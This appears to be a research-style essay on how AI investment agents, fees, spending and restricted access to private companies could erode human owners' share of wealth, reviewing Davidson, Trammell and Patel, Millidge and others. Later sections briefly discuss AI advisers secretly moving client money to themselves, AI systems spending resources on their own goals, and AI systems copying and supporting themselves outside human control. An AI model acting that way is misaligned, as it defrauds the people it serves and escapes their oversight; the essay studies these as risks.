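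If AI speeds up growth, how agents charge matters a lot. A fee of 0.1% of assets is 2% of a 5% return but only 0.1% of a 100% return. It halves owners' share of wealth in about 700 years, however fast the economy grows. A fee of 20% of profits halves their share by the time wealth has doubled five times. That takes 71 years at 5% growth, but only five years if wealth doubles every year.

### Costs, ownership and spending

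Real agents spend much of their fees on salaries, computers and offices. If they spent 90% of their fees and reinvested the rest, a fee of 2% of returns would take about 170 doublings to halve owners' share, instead of 50. Owners would still be poorer than if they had paid no fees, but most of the difference would have gone to costs. Some of those costs are income for others, such as power companies or well-paid analysts, who might reinvest it.

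Owners also get back part of the fees if they own shares in the agents. If they hold half the shares in the companies that collect the 2%, their net loss is 1%, and their share of total wealth takes 100 doublings to halve. If other people own the remaining shares, the fees redistribute wealth among humans without reducing the total that humans own.

Owners' spending usually matters more than fees. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* reports that US universities and colleges spent an average of 4.9% of their endowments in fiscal 2025 and earned an average of 7.7% a year over the previous decade. A university that earned and spent at those rates would spend nearly two-thirds of its return, and would need gifts for its endowment to grow faster than the remainder allowed.

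Spending reduces owners' share of total wealth if others spend less, though it isn't a loss in the way a fee is, because owners get something they want. Suppose owners spend a third of their returns and pay 2% to agents who spend nothing. Owners' share halves after total wealth has doubled about nine times, compared with 50 times if they spent nothing. Losing a small part of their returns is therefore more dangerous if it goes to AI systems that never consume anything.

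### Capital that earns more without charging a fee

Informed traders who use their own money charge no fees, but their wealth could still grow faster than that of passive owners. If they started with 1% of all wealth and earned 10% a year while everyone else earned 5%, they would own half of all wealth after 99 years.

Traders in a stock market couldn't keep earning such high returns as their share of the money grew. Suppose the market returns 5% on average. Traders with 1% of the money can earn 10% if everyone else earns about 4.95%. Once they have half the money, they can earn 10% only if everyone else earns nothing on average. Passive owners who hold the market still earn 5%, so the other active traders would have to lose money. The traders would run out of people to beat long before they held half the money. Medallion's owners already have to invest most of their profits elsewhere.

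Informed traders can take from passive owners only what those owners lose when they trade. At Pedersen's figure of 0.24% a year, passive owners' share would take about 290 years to halve, even if the traders had no costs and reinvested everything. Traders could gain on passive owners much faster by holding assets that passive owners can't buy.

### Why some households earn more

Most people don't hold the whole market, and their returns vary a great deal. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses tax records to measure the returns of most Norwegians aged 20 to 75 between 2005 and 2015. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th. Debt explains much of this gap, since people near the bottom paid interest on debts larger than their assets.

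For financial wealth alone, such as bank deposits and shares, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 points, which is still more than most funds charge. Over 40 years, a gap that size would leave the richer person with almost twice as much for every krone invested.

Richer people own more shares, so part of their extra return is compensation for risk. But they also earned more on safe assets, partly because banks pay higher rates on large deposits. That gap narrows considerably if free banking services are counted as part of the return on a deposit. In a similar 2018 study, Bach, Calvet and Sodini attributed most of the relationship between wealth and returns to compensation for risk, but Fagereng and colleagues found that risk doesn't explain all of it.

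The differences also last. Wealth, choice of assets and other observable characteristics explained about a third of the variation in returns on net worth. Allowing for a lasting advantage or disadvantage for each person raised the share explained to about half. Some people might, for example, be better at comparing bank accounts or running a business.

Private companies matter most among the very richest. The top 0.01% of Norwegians kept 85% of their assets in them. Private companies returned an average of 10.4% a year after inflation, compared with 4.2% for shares and other risky financial assets. Their returns varied greatly between owners. The estimates may also be too high, because Fagereng and colleagues used company values reported for tax, which owners have a reason to understate.

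### What the rich pay for

Thomas Piketty's *University Endowments, Education and Social Mobility* (2014) reports a similar pattern among American universities. Between 1980 and 2010, endowments below $100 million earned an average of 6.2% a year after inflation and management costs. Those above $1 billion earned 8.8%, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%. At these rates, a dollar would have grown over those 30 years to about $6 in a small endowment and about $18 in the top three.

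Piketty attributes Harvard's advantage to economies of scale. Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year managing its $30 billion endowment, or about 0.3% of it. The same team would have cost about 10% of a $1 billion endowment every year. If expertise explains Harvard's advantage, cheap AI advisers should remove most of it.

But others doubt that expertise explains it. *Do Some University Endowments earn Alpha* (2012) found that the top endowments did better mainly because of the types of asset they held, and found no evidence that they were good at choosing managers. Tuo Chen of Columbia University studied endowments from 2000 to 2013 and concluded that the larger ones were earning compensation for risk, according to Chief Investment Officer's *The Yale (and Harvard, Stanford, MIT…) Model*. If so, a small university could have earned more by taking the same risks, provided it could buy the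 same assets.

The advantage of size has also been less reliable lately. Institutional Investor's *Performance of Small and Large Endowments Once Again Diverge* reports that in the 2024 fiscal year, endowments below $50 million returned 13% and those above $5 billion returned 9.1%. Small endowments hold more listed shares, which had done very well. The largest endowments were still ahead over ten years, returning 8.3% a year compared with an average of 6.8% for all endowments. In 2025, the average returns of different size groups were within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

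Better technology may not close such gaps even if everyone gets it. *Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) models investors who differ in how much information they can process. When everyone's capacity grows in the same proportion, the better-informed investors gain most, because they buy more of the shares that are about to do well. This pushes up the prices of those shares, and less informed investors move to safer assets with lower returns. In a 2015 draft, Kacperczyk and colleagues put the gap between the two groups at about 3 percentage points a year in US data.

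The result depends on AI multiplying people's existing abilities. If a beginner and a professional both handed their money to the same AI adviser, their abilities would no longer matter, and the gap in the model should close.

In Mihet's model (*Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap*, 2025), cheaper information drives some small investors out of the market. When taking part in the market costs less, as it did with online brokers, more small investors buy shares and inequality falls. Mihet interprets US data as showing that cheaper participation mattered more before 2001 and cheaper information has mattered more since, and concludes that subsidising information alone can make inequality worse.

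An AI system could raise or lower the share of returns that passive owners keep, depending on whether it helps nervous savers start buying index funds or helps hedge funds read more documents. So far, technology may have more often lowered that share. Gambacorta, Gambacorta and Mihet, in *FinTech, Investor Sophistication and Financial Portfolio Choices*, found that the gap in returns between sophisticated and unsophisticated Italian households generally grew as financial technology improved between 2004 and 2020.

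### Whether AI advisers would keep humans level

If AI systems did nearly all work, people would earn little from wages, and their place in the economy would depend on what they owned. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could slowly lose influence in such a world without any AI system seizing power. Davidson, who wrote the 2020 post on agency and AI with Carlier, is unconvinced by the economic part of this argument.

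In Davidson (2025), *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, humans start out owning the capital, and AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI systems, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated, but among humans.

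The point about wages doesn't apply to limited-liability rents, because underbidding can't remove them. A tax would reduce owners' losses. If AI systems took 10% of owners' returns and a government taxed away half of that and returned it to the owners, owners' share would halve after 20 doublings instead of 10.

Davidson also assumes that AI advisers don't sabotage their clients. If an adviser secretly moved money to itself, the owner would lose more than the fee. People might also tolerate losses they knew about. In the most plausible opposing scenario Davidson could construct, people gradually come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own goals, and the investors who object become a shrinking minority. Davidson still guesses that, if AI is aligned, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as power becoming extremely concentrated among a few humans.

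### Access to private companies

A common reply to Davidson is that even a perfect adviser can't buy assets its client isn't legally allowed to buy. In 2025, most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest directly in OpenAI or Anthropic. But the same rules would keep out most AI systems, so the rules favour well-connected humans over other humans rather than AI systems over humanity. An AI system inside one of these companies might be an exception, because it would already be where the growth was.

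Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect large investors' advantage in access to investments to grow after automation. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to about 19% now. They attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. A company can't explain its technology to the public without helping its rivals, but a large investor can afford to investigate it in private and will therefore pay more for a share than the public would.

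Companies sell shares to the public to raise money from more investors, but they would gain little by listing if a few people had nearly all the money. Private ownership could then reinforce itself, because the people who were already rich would get the best returns and hold even more of the money, leaving companies with less reason to list.

Suppose private firms make up 19% of corporate capital and return 10% a year, while listed companies return 5%, so that all corporate capital together returns 5.95%. An owner who can buy only listed shares gets 84% of that return. She loses 0.95 percentage points a year, more than nine times what a 0.1% fee would take. The loss wouldn't appear in any record of fees, because no agent has charged her anything.

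The 10% is only an assumption, and private equity's record gives some reason to doubt it. Outside investors in funds started since about 2005 have earned roughly what listed shares earned, because managers kept the excess. Small investors would have gained little from access to the average fund, though they might have gained much more from access to Anthropic and OpenAI. Index investors aren't shut out of private companies entirely, because listed companies can own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

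AI might also make private companies easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings into a fund large enough to invest in them. Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt that the gap will disappear. They suggest that governments make it easier for companies to list, and let banks invest deposits more freely.

Trammell and Patel also point out that richer investors may still get better advice. Even if $10,000 buys everyone equally good AI advice, that sum is 1% of a $1 million fortune and 0.001% of a $1 billion one, so a billionaire can afford far more research per decision. They do expect one current advantage to fade. An automated version of the trading firm Jane Street might at first use the same AI budget better than a newcomer, but its old trading secrets would matter less as the world changed.

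### Whether the distribution of wealth would freeze

If everyone had equally good advisers and could buy the same assets, all fortunes might grow at the same rate. People who were rich before automation would stay rich, and nobody could catch up by working or starting a company. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Scott Alexander, 2025) discusses this argument, which comes from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge.

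Owners would keep nearly all their returns in this scenario, but many people own very little. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the listed shares held by US households, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of the wealth poorer people do have is in their homes, which may not gain much from automation.

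Alexander gives several reasons why the distribution of wealth might not stay fixed. Voters who accept inequality today because it rewards work might be less patient with immortal billionaires who do nothing, and Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax large fortunes. Rich people might also divide their money among a great many children.

Different rates of saving would keep changing the distribution too. Alexander imagines that everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Somebody who invests half of one payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything has only the next payment. At such returns, a person who started saving a year earlier could stay far ahead permanently.

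Luck could make owners' wealth unequal even if they all saved the same amount. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* argues that owners whose AI systems happened to pick the best projects early would pull ahead and keep growing, until a single conglomerate owned everything worth owning. Suppose each owner's adviser puts all her money into one project a year, which is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 20%. The average return is 5% a year, so after 40 years the average owner has 7 times her original wealth. But a year of gain and a year of loss together leave an owner only 4% richer, so the typical owner has just 2.2 times her original wealth, and a lucky few own most of the total.

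An owner who spreads her money over all the projects avoids this and ends up with about 7 times her wealth. If one conglomerate took over the economy, she would own shares in it. This works only if she can buy into every project, but according to the post, the leading AI companies and their investors are likely to have a head start.

Trammell and Patel add that an owner can lose as much through caution as through bad luck. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, nearly all wealth eventually goes to people who follow something close to the *Kelly rule*, a formula for choosing the level of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If an owner kept everything in a bank account, her share of total wealth would slowly shrink even if the bank charged no fees.

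### The landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects humans to become minor players, much as aristocrats did after the Industrial Revolution (*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, 2024). Aristocrats had owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost that position within 100 to 200 years. Land stopped being the most valuable kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms whose founders had started with little money.

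Aristocrats could have lost their position this way without paying an agent anything. Suppose land makes up 80% of all wealth and grows by 1% a year, while industry makes up 20% and grows by 4%. After a century, land would make up 18% of the total. A family that kept its land would be almost three times as rich, but its share of the country's wealth would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

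An aristocratic family with equal shares of the land and the factories would have kept its place, and index funds now make such diversification cheap. But Millidge replies that nobody can index a whole economy, because an index fund can't buy start-ups. The fastest-growing firms may also need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of the company. Trammell and Patel describe the same problem of access. Faster growth would make it worse, since a new company could become enormous before it listed.

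Millidge also argues that if owners lose even 1% of new value to AI systems in each round of growth, the loss compounds until their share is negligible. That is true eventually, but by the halving formula, total wealth would have to double 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰, before a 1% leak halved the owners' share. The argument is much stronger with Millidge's estimate that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, because a leak of half would halve their share every two doublings.

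However, the returns that owners lose to agents today mostly go to other people. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were human, and they got rich partly through their own work and ideas. If AI systems did that work but couldn't own property, the new fortunes would belong to their owners. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on AI systems being able to keep and invest money for themselves.

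Legal ownership might also give people less control than it seems to. Millidge notes that shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and expects the gap to widen when AI systems run companies too quickly and in too much detail for people to follow. Owners might keep receiving 98% of the returns while having little say in what the companies did.

Millidge thinks people could still become much richer as their share shrank. To preserve that share too, he wants to prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves without human control. He sees little direct economic reason to build systems that independent, because customers would rather pay for ones that follow instructions, but he worries that companies will give their AI systems a little more independence each year to save money.
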